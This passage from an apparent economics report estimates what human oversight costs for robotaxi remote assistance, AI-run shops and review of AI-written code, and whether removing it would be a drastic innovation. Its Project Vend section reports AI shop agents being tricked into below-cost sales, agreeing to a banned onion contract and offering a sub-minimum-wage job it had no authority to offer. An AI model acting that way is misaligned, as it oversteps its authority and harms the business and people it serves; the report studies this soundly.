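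Arrow's test therefore depends on how thoroughly rivals check AI work. If they rely on quick sign-offs, their unit cost is already about $59, and a firm that drops the last five minutes of review gains almost nothing. If customers or the law require proper checks, their unit cost is about $187, and a firm exempt from that requirement could save up to 70% before added losses from uncaught mistakes. Those losses would be larger than the losses from dropping quick sign-offs, because proper checks catch more mistakes.

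A firm can find out which kind of review it has by planting errors. If its reviewers catch only 20% of them, and are no better with real mistakes, the break-even loss for GPT-5's catastrophes rises from about $4,700 to $23,500. The test is imperfect because reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

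## Operating records of robotaxis and AI-managed shops

Human oversight probably makes up 3% to 9% of the cost of a ride in a Waymo driverless taxi, compared with 28% to 99% for the office work in the GDPval test. A ride still needs a car, however little help the driving system needs from people. At 9%, removing oversight could be drastic only if the price elasticity of demand across the whole market were above about 11.

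### Remote assistance per ride

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Over a full week, 70 agents supply

70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 agent-hours,

which is about 1.8 minutes per ride. The agents answer requests from the cars and do not approve each manoeuvre, so many rides may need no help at all. Waymo still has to pay the agents to be available.

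At an illustrative $30 an hour, this time costs 88 cents per ride. If a ride costs $20 to provide, oversight is about 4% of unit cost. Even if removing it caused no extra losses, the innovation would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand were above about 23.

Stumpf (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that by October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars and was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. If the number of agents grew in line with the fleet, about 93 would now be on duty and each ride would use 1.9 minutes of their time. If the number stayed at 70, each ride would use 1.4 minutes.

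### Wages, fares and the oversight share

Waymo does not publish its agents' pay. ZipRecruiter (2026) put average pay for US jobs matching the word "Waymo" at $18.21 an hour, but those jobs include many kinds of work. About half of the agents are in the Philippines, where wages are much lower. Benefits, training and office space raise the cost of an agent above the wage, so the table below uses a range from $18 to $45 an hour.

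FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley cost estimate of roughly $1.40 a mile. Waymo's cars drove about ten miles per ride in February, including miles without a passenger, so a ride costs about $14 by this estimate.

Fares suggest a higher figure. TaxiPoint reports a median Waymo fare of $17.25 for the five weeks to January 1, 2026. Revenue estimates are fairly close to this. Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* gives annualised revenue of $355 million for February, or about $17 per ride, and FutureSearch's more recent figure of $130 million a quarter works out at about $20. But if Waymo sells rides for less than they cost to provide, the oversight share is smaller than the last column of the table shows.

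| Hourly cost of an agent | Oversight cost per ride | Share of a $14 ride | Share of a $20 ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $0.53 | 3.8% (elasticity above 26) | 2.6% (above 38) |
| $30 | $0.88 | 6.3% (above 16) | 4.4% (above 23) |
| $45 | $1.32 | 9.5% (above 11) | 6.6% (above 15) |

The $1.40 a mile may include some fixed costs, such as mapping a city, which do not belong in unit cost. But even with a unit cost of $10 and agents at $45 an hour, the share would be only 13%, and the elasticity would have to exceed 7.6. The highest ride-hailing estimate considered earlier, for women using Uber in Cairo, was 5.1.

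Switching to a cheaper car could save Waymo three times as much as dismissing every remote agent at $30 an hour. Each of its Jaguar cars costs about $175,000, of which $100,000 is for sensors and computers, according to om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026). If a car lasts five years and provides 20 rides a day, the Jaguar costs $4.79 per ride. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, might cost $75,000 in all, or $2.05 per ride. FutureSearch reports that the Ojai began carrying paying passengers in Phoenix in July 2026.

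Less empty driving would also lower costs. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 47.9% of its California miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Returning to the second-quarter share would save nearly one mile per ride, or about $1.30 at $1.40 a mile.

### How often the cars need help

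The number of agents on duty does not measure how often they intervene. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often this happens, and none gave a figure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility replied that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could be misleading.

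Waymo told Markey that the data was a trade secret that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. It added that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that the driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A firm judging whether Waymo could soon do without its agents would need the data, so keeping it secret may protect any cost advantage Waymo gains by removing oversight.

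State records reported by Hubbard show 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so this measure does not show the improvement that Waymo described. Stops are only some of the requests, though, because a car can also request advice while moving.

Combining the California rate with Waymo's worldwide staffing in February gives about 44 minutes of paid agent time per stop. Waymo said in its reply that a typical exchange lasts only seconds, so most of the paid time must go to waiting, requests that do not involve a stop, and other duties. Fewer requests would lower the cost of oversight only if Waymo also kept fewer agents on standby.

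Waymo may not be able to cut its remote staff very far, because many cars sometimes need help at the same time. In a filing about a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo described cars blocking junctions while they waited for remote confirmation. Zoox faces a similar limit, and said in its reply that if its remote staff are too busy, it may bring in more of them or put fewer robotaxis on the road. This kind of oversight belongs in unit cost because the number of rides a company can offer depends on it.

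Dropping remote assistance would also leave the cars to handle those stops alone. With agents at $30 an hour, Waymo would save about $22 for each stop that now gets remote help. If one stop in five left a car stranded and sending someone to move it cost $150, the added cost would average $30 per stop, and Waymo would lose money by dismissing its agents.

Remote help can cause errors as well as prevent them. All seven companies told Markey that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

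### Staff outside the count

Waymo's 70 agents include a US team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Some of this is ordinary taxi work, so counting all of the team's time overstates oversight. But the count appears to omit the supervisors who check the agents' answers and the instructors who retrain them every six months. The $45 rate in the table includes some margin for these costs.

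Most other fleet staff do not oversee the driving system, so their wages belong with other unit costs. Waymo's reply lists mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare the cars for passengers. It also mentions professional drivers who validate the technology. These drivers do oversee the system, as do safety engineers, but the number of drivers and engineers depends more on new software and new cities than on the number of rides.

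These fixed costs can be very large. At $30 an hour, 70 agents cost about $18 million a year. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to FutureSearch. That loss includes research and other fixed costs, so the cost of oversight would look negligible next to it.

Regulation could raise the agents' cost. Markey's office objects to remote staff overseas, partly because they don't have to hold a US driver's licence. If an agent costs $8 an hour in the Philippines and $30 in the United States, moving every job to the United States would raise the cost of oversight from 2.8% to 4.3% of a $20 ride. Removing oversight would still save far too little to be a drastic innovation.

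### The saving from earlier reductions

A rule on the number of cars per agent would matter more. According to an industry newsletter quoted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, then loosened the rule. The Chinese company Pony.ai had reached 20 vehicles per operator by early 2025, and Waymo now has about 43.

The next table applies these ratios to Waymo's fleet and rides in February, with staff at $30 an hour and other costs of $19 per ride. The last row represents a safety operator in every car, as in Waymo's London trials.

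| Vehicles per person | Staff time per ride | Oversight cost per ride | Oversight share | Elasticity needed to remove the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.8 minutes | $0.88 | 4% | Above 23 |
| 20 | 3.8 minutes | $1.89 | 9% | Above 11 |
| 3 | 25 minutes | $12.60 | 40% | Above 2.5 |
| 1 | 76 minutes | $37.80 | 67% | Above 1.5 |

With these costs, moving from one person per car to one for every 43 cars lowers unit cost by 65%, from about $57 to $20, which would be drastic at any elasticity above 1.5. Removing the last remote agents would save very little more. If a regulator held one robotaxi firm to one person for every three cars, a rival with Waymo's ratio would have a 37% lower unit cost, which is drastic if the market elasticity exceeds 2.7.

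Chinese wages and fares differ from American ones, so the table does not estimate any Chinese company's costs. It does suggest that the largest saving from reducing human oversight comes well before oversight is removed completely.

### Project Vend

A shop's large cost is instead the goods it sells. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small business that AI agents ran from Anthropic's San Francisco office and later also from its New York and London offices. Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, supplied the hardware and software.

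The shopkeeper, a version of Anthropic's Claude model called Claudius, chose products, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. One day's sales came to $408.75, about twice the target. By then, sales for the quarter had reached $2,649.20 of a planned $15,000.

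Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with authority over Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite the chief executive, and credits the required checks on prices and delivery times. So an automated check can replace some human oversight, but a second copy of the same model may miss the same errors.

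Staff at Andon Labs and Anthropic still did shop work, stocking the shelves and delivering goods. People also supervised the agents, which included checking purchases, since Claudius had no way to pay suppliers itself, and stepping in when the agents made bad decisions. When an employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive, the project's human overseers had to take back control.

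Customers caught some of the other mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree to sell 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic's payroll for supervising the shop would not include this help, and an ordinary shop could not count on it.

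The onion contract also suggests what an unsupervised error might cost. The agreed price was $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. If the market price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260, before any legal penalty.

Anthropic's employees often tried to trick the agents, so the shop probably had more trouble than most would. Yet a shop known to have no human supervisor might attract people who want to trick its agents, so an error rate measured while people are checking could understate the added loss once the checking stops. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system. The models date from 2025, however, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

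### Supervision, stock and wages

Anthropic doesn't report its supervisors' hours, but the day with $408.75 in sales allows a rough estimate of their share of costs. The chief executive agent had ordered a profit margin of at least 50%, so the goods would have cost at most about $204. If stocking and delivery took an hour and supervision took 20 minutes, both at $30 an hour, supervision would account for $10 of a total cost of $244, again about 4%.

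On a day with only $50 in sales, the same $10 of supervision might be more than a fifth of the cost. Oversight can be a large share of a very small business's costs because checking an order for 12 cans takes about as long as checking one for 1,200. As a shop grows, its cost of goods rises roughly in line with sales, but its supervision cost doesn't have to.

Most shops also pay rent, which is usually a fixed cost. The next table gives monthly costs for a hypothetical street shop with an AI manager and a part-time human supervisor.

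| Item | Monthly cost | Share of budget | Share of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | $24,000 | 57% | 69% |
| Shop staff | $9,000 | 21% | 26% |
| Rent | $7,000 | 17% | – |
| Supervisor, 40 hours at $40 | $1,600 | 4% | 5% |
| AI model | $400 | 1% | 1% |

The figures in the unit-cost column are based on the assumption that the hours of shop staff and the supervisor both vary with sales. Removing the supervisor would be drastic only if the elasticity of demand in the shop's whole market were above about 22. Halving the supervisor's hours would save $800 a month, while a 4% discount from suppliers would save $960.

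The supervisor accounts for 80% of the $2,000 spent on managing the shop. If a company sold the management as a separate service, with the supervisor included, oversight's share of the service's cost would be close to the shares in the GDPval test. But management, like customer support, is a small part of the buyer's costs, about 6% here, so even if the elasticity of demand for the shop's goods were 5, the elasticity of demand for management would be only about 0.3, unless shops switched to the service from something else.

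Shops might well switch to AI management, because many now pay human managers. If switching raised the elasticity of demand for AI management to 1.5, the saving required for a drastic innovation would be 67%. Removing supervisors would then be a drastic innovation if added losses used up less than about $270 of the $1,600 saved on each shop.

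## Operating records of software teams

Human review may account for 14% to 82% of the cost of an AI-written software change, depending mainly on how carefully people check the change and how long they spend directing the AI system. For most software companies, though, review is a development cost that does not rise with the number of customers, so removing it could raise profits considerably without being drastic in Arrow's sense.

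A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. The people in charge of the program can merge it into the main version or reject it. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before that decision and may approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections.

### Review and incidents in the Faros data

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses about two years of records, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. The records come from systems that track tasks, code and failures. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI tools least with the two when they used them most.

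| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% |
| Bugs per change | +28.7% |
| Incidents per change | +242.7% |

The 31% rise in unreviewed changes counts only those that neither a person nor an AI system reviewed. AI systems reviewed a quarter of all changes by the end, up from none in Faros' 2025 dataset, so the number that no person reviewed probably rose by more than 31%. Developers using AI tools submitted most of the changes, and independent AI agents submitted fewer than 1%.

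Faros's data cannot show that missing review caused the incidents, because Faros reports correlations between team averages and does not compare the incident rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes. Changes also became larger as AI use grew, and Faros has not yet checked whether the increase in incidents remains after allowing for size. Faros itself blames the quality of the code before it reaches reviewers.

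The increase in unreviewed changes also looks too small to explain the rise in incidents. Suppose that, of every 100 changes, 10 originally went unreviewed and one caused an incident. After the reported increases, about 13 would go unreviewed and 3.4 would cause incidents. Nearly four in five of the extra unreviewed changes would have to cause an incident for the lack of review to explain the whole rise.

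The 242.7% rise in incidents per change is hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, so the number of changes would have to have fallen by more than half, but merged changes per developer rose by 16.2%. The measures may cover different groups of teams, since Faros included any measure for which at least six companies had data.

Faros also has a commercial interest in the results. The report recommends giving agents better background information, and Faros sells a platform that helps companies choose that information and monitor AI coding, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, acknowledges this interest but thinks the effects are too large, and too consistent with other sources, to dismiss.

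### A company that reduced human review

One company's record suggests that human review can fall substantially without an obvious increase in failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a customer-support software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year.

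By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. It was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while reviewers still approved about half of all changes without comment. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

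After the company stopped reviewing some changes, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. Developers who submitted AI-written changes also did not become more likely to follow them with a bug fix rather than a new feature. He et al. caution that these measures miss many defects, including those that make code harder to maintain years later. The changes the company stopped reviewing may also have been mostly the safer ones, in which case dropping the remaining reviews would cause larger losses.

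### Human review of agents' changes on GitHub

Public projects provide a broader sample. The AIDev dataset, described in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), contains 932,791 pull requests that AI agents wrote on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A smaller set with fuller records covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests in this smaller set.

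*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of this smaller set had no recorded review. AI systems alone reviewed another 22.7%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Much of this reflects how the projects treat code in general. In projects with changes by both agents and human authors, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human authors' changes. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with less than 2% of their comments on human authors' changes.

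Duma and colleagues could not count people who read a change and approved it without commenting, so the 15.9% figure is a poor estimate of how often people looked at the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of changes but commented on only 21%, so a count based on comments would have missed more than two-thirds of the human reviews.

### How much AI-written code maintainers reject

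The added loss from dropping review depends partly on how many changes reviewers would have rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset, in projects with at least 500 stars (a measure of popularity). Maintainers rejected 4,274 of them (39%) and merged the other 6,774.

If each review costs $50, dropping review saves $5,000 per hundred changes. If all 39 of the rejected changes went into the program, the firm would break even if each one cost it about $130. But some of the rejected changes may have been harmless. Osmani cites research in which reviewers had abandoned 38% of rejected agent pull requests. If only half of the 39 did damage, the firm would break even at about $260 per harmful change.

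FrontierCode, a test by the coding company Cognition, measures the quality of AI-written changes more directly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best in its comparison. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the first version gave zero to any change that failed a requirement a maintainer would insist on, and gave other changes full or partial marks for overall quality. The 49.1% is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

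If version 2.0 follows the same rule, the average score cannot be higher than the share of changes that pass. Maintainers would therefore reject at most 51% of the changes. If the passing changes scored 80% on average, maintainers would reject about 39%. Changes in everyday work should pass more often, because Cognition chose difficult tasks for the test.

Automated tests are not enough to replace these judgments. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes written by AI agents that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so current agents working with a maintainer would probably do better.

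Some rejected changes would also work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a grading scheme that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. A firm that merged a badly organised change might notice no loss until somebody had to modify the code, so a short trial without review would underestimate L.

### How far people remain involved at AI companies

AI companies have handed over more of their coding to AI than most companies have. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from an amended version that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter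 as in 2024.

Anthropic's people cannot be reading all of that code as they once might have. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to review 45 times as much at the same pace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the main constraint on the company's programming by June.

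Anthropic has automated part of its code review with a Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge, according to a passage from the company quoted on the link blog skybrian. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic used at the time, so automated review can find errors that other checks miss. The test does not measure how many errors people catch that the automated reviewer would miss.

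Osmani reports that the automated reviewer raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests with a substantive review from 16% to 54%. If so, most changes had previously received little more than a quick look. Removing human review from such a process would save less than careful review would cost.

Human developers review Google's AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

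The 88% does not measure oversight, because steering an AI system can mean deciding what to build, which is part of the work rather than oversight of it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A person may also have reviewed some of the 12% of DeepMind's changes that needed no steering or contribution.

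Anthropic also wrote in its filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Even a company whose AI system writes nearly all its code may therefore keep some people for reasons other than the cost of checking each change.

### Review time and waiting time

The 441.5% increase in the Faros data is in elapsed time, most of which may be waiting. If a change used to spend one day in review and now spends 5.4 days, but the reviewer still reads it for 30 minutes at $100 an hour, the labour cost is $50 in both cases.

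Other evidence suggests that the time people spend on each review has increased by much less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

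Reviewers have reason to spend somewhat longer on an agent's change. Osmani points out that a human author can explain why they made a change the way they did, but developers usually discard an agent's reasoning after it produces the code. The reviewer then has to work out what the change was meant to do. Osmani suggests that agents attach a record of their decisions to each change, which would reduce the work of reviewing but not eliminate it.

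Delay can still be expensive. If a new feature would earn $500 a day, waiting an extra four days costs $2,000, far more than the $50 review. A company might drop review to avoid this loss, even if its reviewers cost almost nothing. It could also keep the review and pay for more reviewers, which would often be worthwhile at these figures. The $2,000 is a loss from releasing the feature late, not part of the cost of serving another customer.

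### The oversight share of one change

Spending on the AI model is the best-measured part of the cost. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer used $856 of Claude Code in April 2026 and produced 44.3 pull requests, or about $19 each. That figure excludes automated reviewers and any other AI tools.

None of these studies timed the reviewers. If each review took 109 minutes and cost $86, as in the GDPval test, review would account for 82% of the combined cost of the model and review. But an ordinary change probably takes less time to review. About 30 of each developer's 44 monthly changes received a human review, so at 109 minutes each, a developer doing an equal share of the reviewing would spend about 55 hours a month on it.

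A more realistic estimate accounts for the company's mix of careful and quick reviews. Suppose that a review with comments takes 45 minutes, an approval without comment takes five, and an hour of an engineer's time costs $100. Since 21% of changes receive comments, 47% are approved without comment and the rest get no human review, the average is about 12 minutes, or $20, per change.

The table also shows the effect of including an hour for the author to plan the change and instruct the AI system. This time counts as doing the work, so it belongs in r. The last column applies only to a firm that sells individual changes.

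| Review | Review cost | Model cost | Author's time | Oversight share | Elasticity needed if there are no added losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval review of every change | $86 | $19 | $0 | 82% | Above 1.2 |
| 30 minutes for every change | $50 | $19 | $0 | 72% | Above 1.4 |
| 30 minutes for every change | $50 | $19 | $100 | 30% | Above 3.4 |
| The company's mixture | $20 | $19 | $0 | 50% | Above 2.0 |
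| The company's mixture | $20 | $19 | $100 | 14% | Above 7.1 |

Under the same assumptions about review times, the company's reviews took an average of about 20 minutes per change in early 2025, when people commented on 39% of changes. The company has therefore already cut review time per change by about 40%, and a rival that still reviewed changes as the company did then would have a larger oversight share.

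If the author's time is not counted, retrying rejected changes raises the total cost but not review's share of it, as in the GDPval test. Spending more on the model lowers that share. In July 2025, developers at the company used about $1.60 of Claude Code per change, less than a tenth of the later figure. With a $20 review and the author's time still excluded, this increase alone would lower oversight's share from about 92% to 50%. Part of the increase came from developers switching from Cursor, another coding tool whose cost is not included, so the true fall would be smaller. Still, oversight's share of the cost can fall as agents do more, even if people spend just as long reviewing each change.

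Firms that stop reviewing code may also spend some of the saved time on other work. Osmani describes Kun Chen, an independent developer who releases about 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start and uses an automated check before merging. If a 10-minute plan replaces a 30-minute review, each change saves only 20 minutes of labour, and the cost of the automated check offsets part of that saving.

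Osmani recommends matching the amount of review to the damage a change could do. A routine settings change might need only an automated check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would go to two different AI reviewers and a person responsible for that system. Using different AI reviewers seems important. When an engineer ran four of them on 146 pull requests, 93.4% of the places flagged as problems were flagged by only one reviewer. Some of those reports may have been false alarms, but a single AI reviewer would have missed most of the places the others flagged.

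### Review as a development cost

Most software companies write a change once and supply it to all their customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 subscribers, each of whom costs $5 a month to serve, mainly in computing and customer support. It reviews 1,000 changes a month at $50 each. Review then costs $50,000 a month, or 50 cents per subscriber, which is about 9% of the total cost of $5.50.

But if the number of subscribers doubled, the company could still release the same 1,000 changes and pay the same $50,000 to review them. Code review is not part of its $5 unit cost, so dropping it would raise monthly profit by up to $50,000 but would not change the monopoly price. The company that He and colleagues studied sells its software as an online service, and its engineers belong to its research and development organisation, so the cost of their reviews doesn't depend directly on the number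 of subscribers either. The same is true of Anthropic's engineers, because heavier use of Claude requires more computing power but not necessarily more code.

Dropping review could even raise unit cost. If the extra errors led to refunds and support requests costing 10 cents per subscriber, the company's unit cost would rise to $5.10. It would still be $40,000 a month better off, but its net saving share in Arrow's test would be −2%. Its monopoly price would go up because dropping review would lower its fixed costs but raise its unit cost.

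The lower fixed cost could still help the company outlast a rival that keeps its reviewers, as in the duopoly considered earlier. The company could also attract customers by spending the saving on more features. That would improve the product, but Arrow's model covers only cheaper ways to make the same product.

Code review is part of unit cost when each sale requires new code. Software agencies that charge clients per change and companies that adapt their program for every customer have to review more code when they sell more. The shares in the table are relevant to these firms, although the elasticity of demand for such work is unknown.

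An agency's clients would probably pay less for unreviewed code. If each client had to spend as much time on an extra check as the agency's reviewer once did, at the same hourly cost, the lower price would cancel what the agency saved by dropping review.

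## Surveys and official estimates of oversight costs

The surveys below suggest that a substantial minority of companies already let AI systems make some changes without human review, but none measures what human oversight costs. A study for the European Commission estimated that cost at €7,764 for a typical AI system. The estimate depends on the system's value rather than on how much work the system does, so it cannot be used as h, the oversight cost per unit, in Arrow's test.

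### Changes released without human approval

In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked 140 people how their organisations test AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said their organisations either let some changes go live based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. The July figure was 75%.

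| Position in August 2026 | All respondents | Organisations using autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building toward this within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Do not use autonomous agents | 16% | – |

Fewer than a third of the organisations using agents had dropped human approval for anything, and these had dropped it only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

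The July and August results are only loosely comparable. VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. About 118 of the August respondents worked for organisations that use agents. If the July group was about as large, the 19-point fall is roughly three times the standard error, too large to be explained by chance alone if the samples were random. Neither sample was random, so the figure could have fallen without any organisation changing its policy.

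An earlier result adds to the doubt. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* put the figure at 66% in June. The survey had 157 respondents that month, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. The June percentage may include organisations without agents, in which case the comparable August figure is 47%. Either way, the rise in July and sharp fall in August seem more likely to reflect a change in who answered than companies reversing their policies within weeks.

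In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release said that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. In June, only 5% fully trusted automated tests. Dropping review would therefore probably add losses for many of these companies, but the survey did not measure how often failures occur, so a company with one failure in a million changes counts the same as a company with one every week.

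### Bans on autonomous decisions

Surveys by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG also seem to show growing caution. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share of technology-sector leaders whose organisations bar AI from deciding alone in certain high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. Blake attributes both figures to a KPMG survey released in October.

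If that release covered the third quarter, the 22% should come from the second. KPMG's technology report for the second quarter, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), covers 100 US executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion but gives no figure for such bans. Elsewhere, KPMG puts the share of enterprises with such bans at 49%, and Cybersecurity Dive gives 43% from another KPMG survey, so 22% looks low. A change in the question or the mix of respondents might explain much of the rise from 22% to 67%, so the 67% is better evidence that such bans are common than that they tripled in three months.

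A ban of this kind is compatible with the permissions that VentureBeat asked about. For example, a bank can forbid an AI system to approve loans alone and still let it correct spelling on the bank's website without review. An earlier survey of 603 business and technology leaders, from July 2025, showed a similar division. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or to work outside their core business. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell products in this area, sponsored the survey.

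Nearly 60% of businesses in a survey described by Cybersecurity Dive planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs. That would add an oversight cost to every unit of output, but whether the cost was large would depend on how long each validation took.

### Checks on AI-written code

Developers who use AI to write code are often the first people to check it. Sonar, which sells software that looks for faults in code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report. The developers estimated that AI accounts for 42% of the code they commit (save to a project's shared record). While 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, only 48% said they always verify it before committing it.

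If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of the developers distrust AI-written code to some degree but do not always check it. They may still check most of it, or leave the checking to a colleague or an automated test. But a company that assumes its developers check everything would overestimate both the cost of its oversight and the protection it provides.

In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 38% of the developers also said that reviewing AI-written code takes more work than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar has an interest in such results, and one chapter of the report presents its own product as the "essential verification layer for AI code". The records of software teams discussed earlier are better evidence of what developers do.

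### Why permission is not a cost figure

Suppose oversight makes up 30% of unit cost at two companies, and every output takes equally long to review. One company stops reviewing 5% of its outputs and the other 90%. Before subtracting any added losses, the first saves 1.5% of unit cost and the second 27%. With a market elasticity of 5, only the 27% saving could be drastic, but both companies would tell VentureBeat that they allow some unreviewed changes.

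None of these surveys measures human oversight as a share of operating cost. VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, and 30% of respondents chose human review, the most common answer. As Plumb points out, this does not show how organisations divide their spending. A company could give that answer whether it spends almost nothing on review or millions.

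KPMG asked technology executives about cost more directly, and in the second quarter 54% said that the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible and actively monitored. Even these companies may leave oversight out of those costs, because a reviewer's salary usually appears in the budget of the reviewer's department. About two-thirds of the executives also named human oversight skills as a challenge in deploying agents. If people with those skills are scarce, their pay will rise and make oversight more expensive.

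Sonar's survey comes closest to estimating oversight's share of cost. According to DIGIT, the survey found that tedious work, such as reviewing and debugging AI output, takes up 24% of a developer's week. But this figure measures working time, not cost, and it includes debugging, which is repair rather than oversight. Even if the whole 24% were review, most of it would be a development cost and not part of unit cost.

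A useful survey would ask an organisation how many outputs it produces, how many of them people review, how long each review takes and what else it costs to produce one more output. It would also have to ask how much the errors reviewers caught would otherwise have cost.

The existing surveys are more informative about whether a firm could have the saving to itself. If about a third of organisations with agents already release some changes unreviewed, a company that starts doing so will often have competitors that already do. Those competitors' costs would limit its price, even if its own costs were far below those of firms that still review everything.

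### The EU's estimate

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and published an assessment of its likely effects. The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated how much time and money a typical firm would need to meet each of the Act's main requirements. They assumed an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and an hourly wage of €32, the average for Europe's information and communication sector.

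| Part of the human oversight requirement | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring dedicated staff | 10 hours | €320 |
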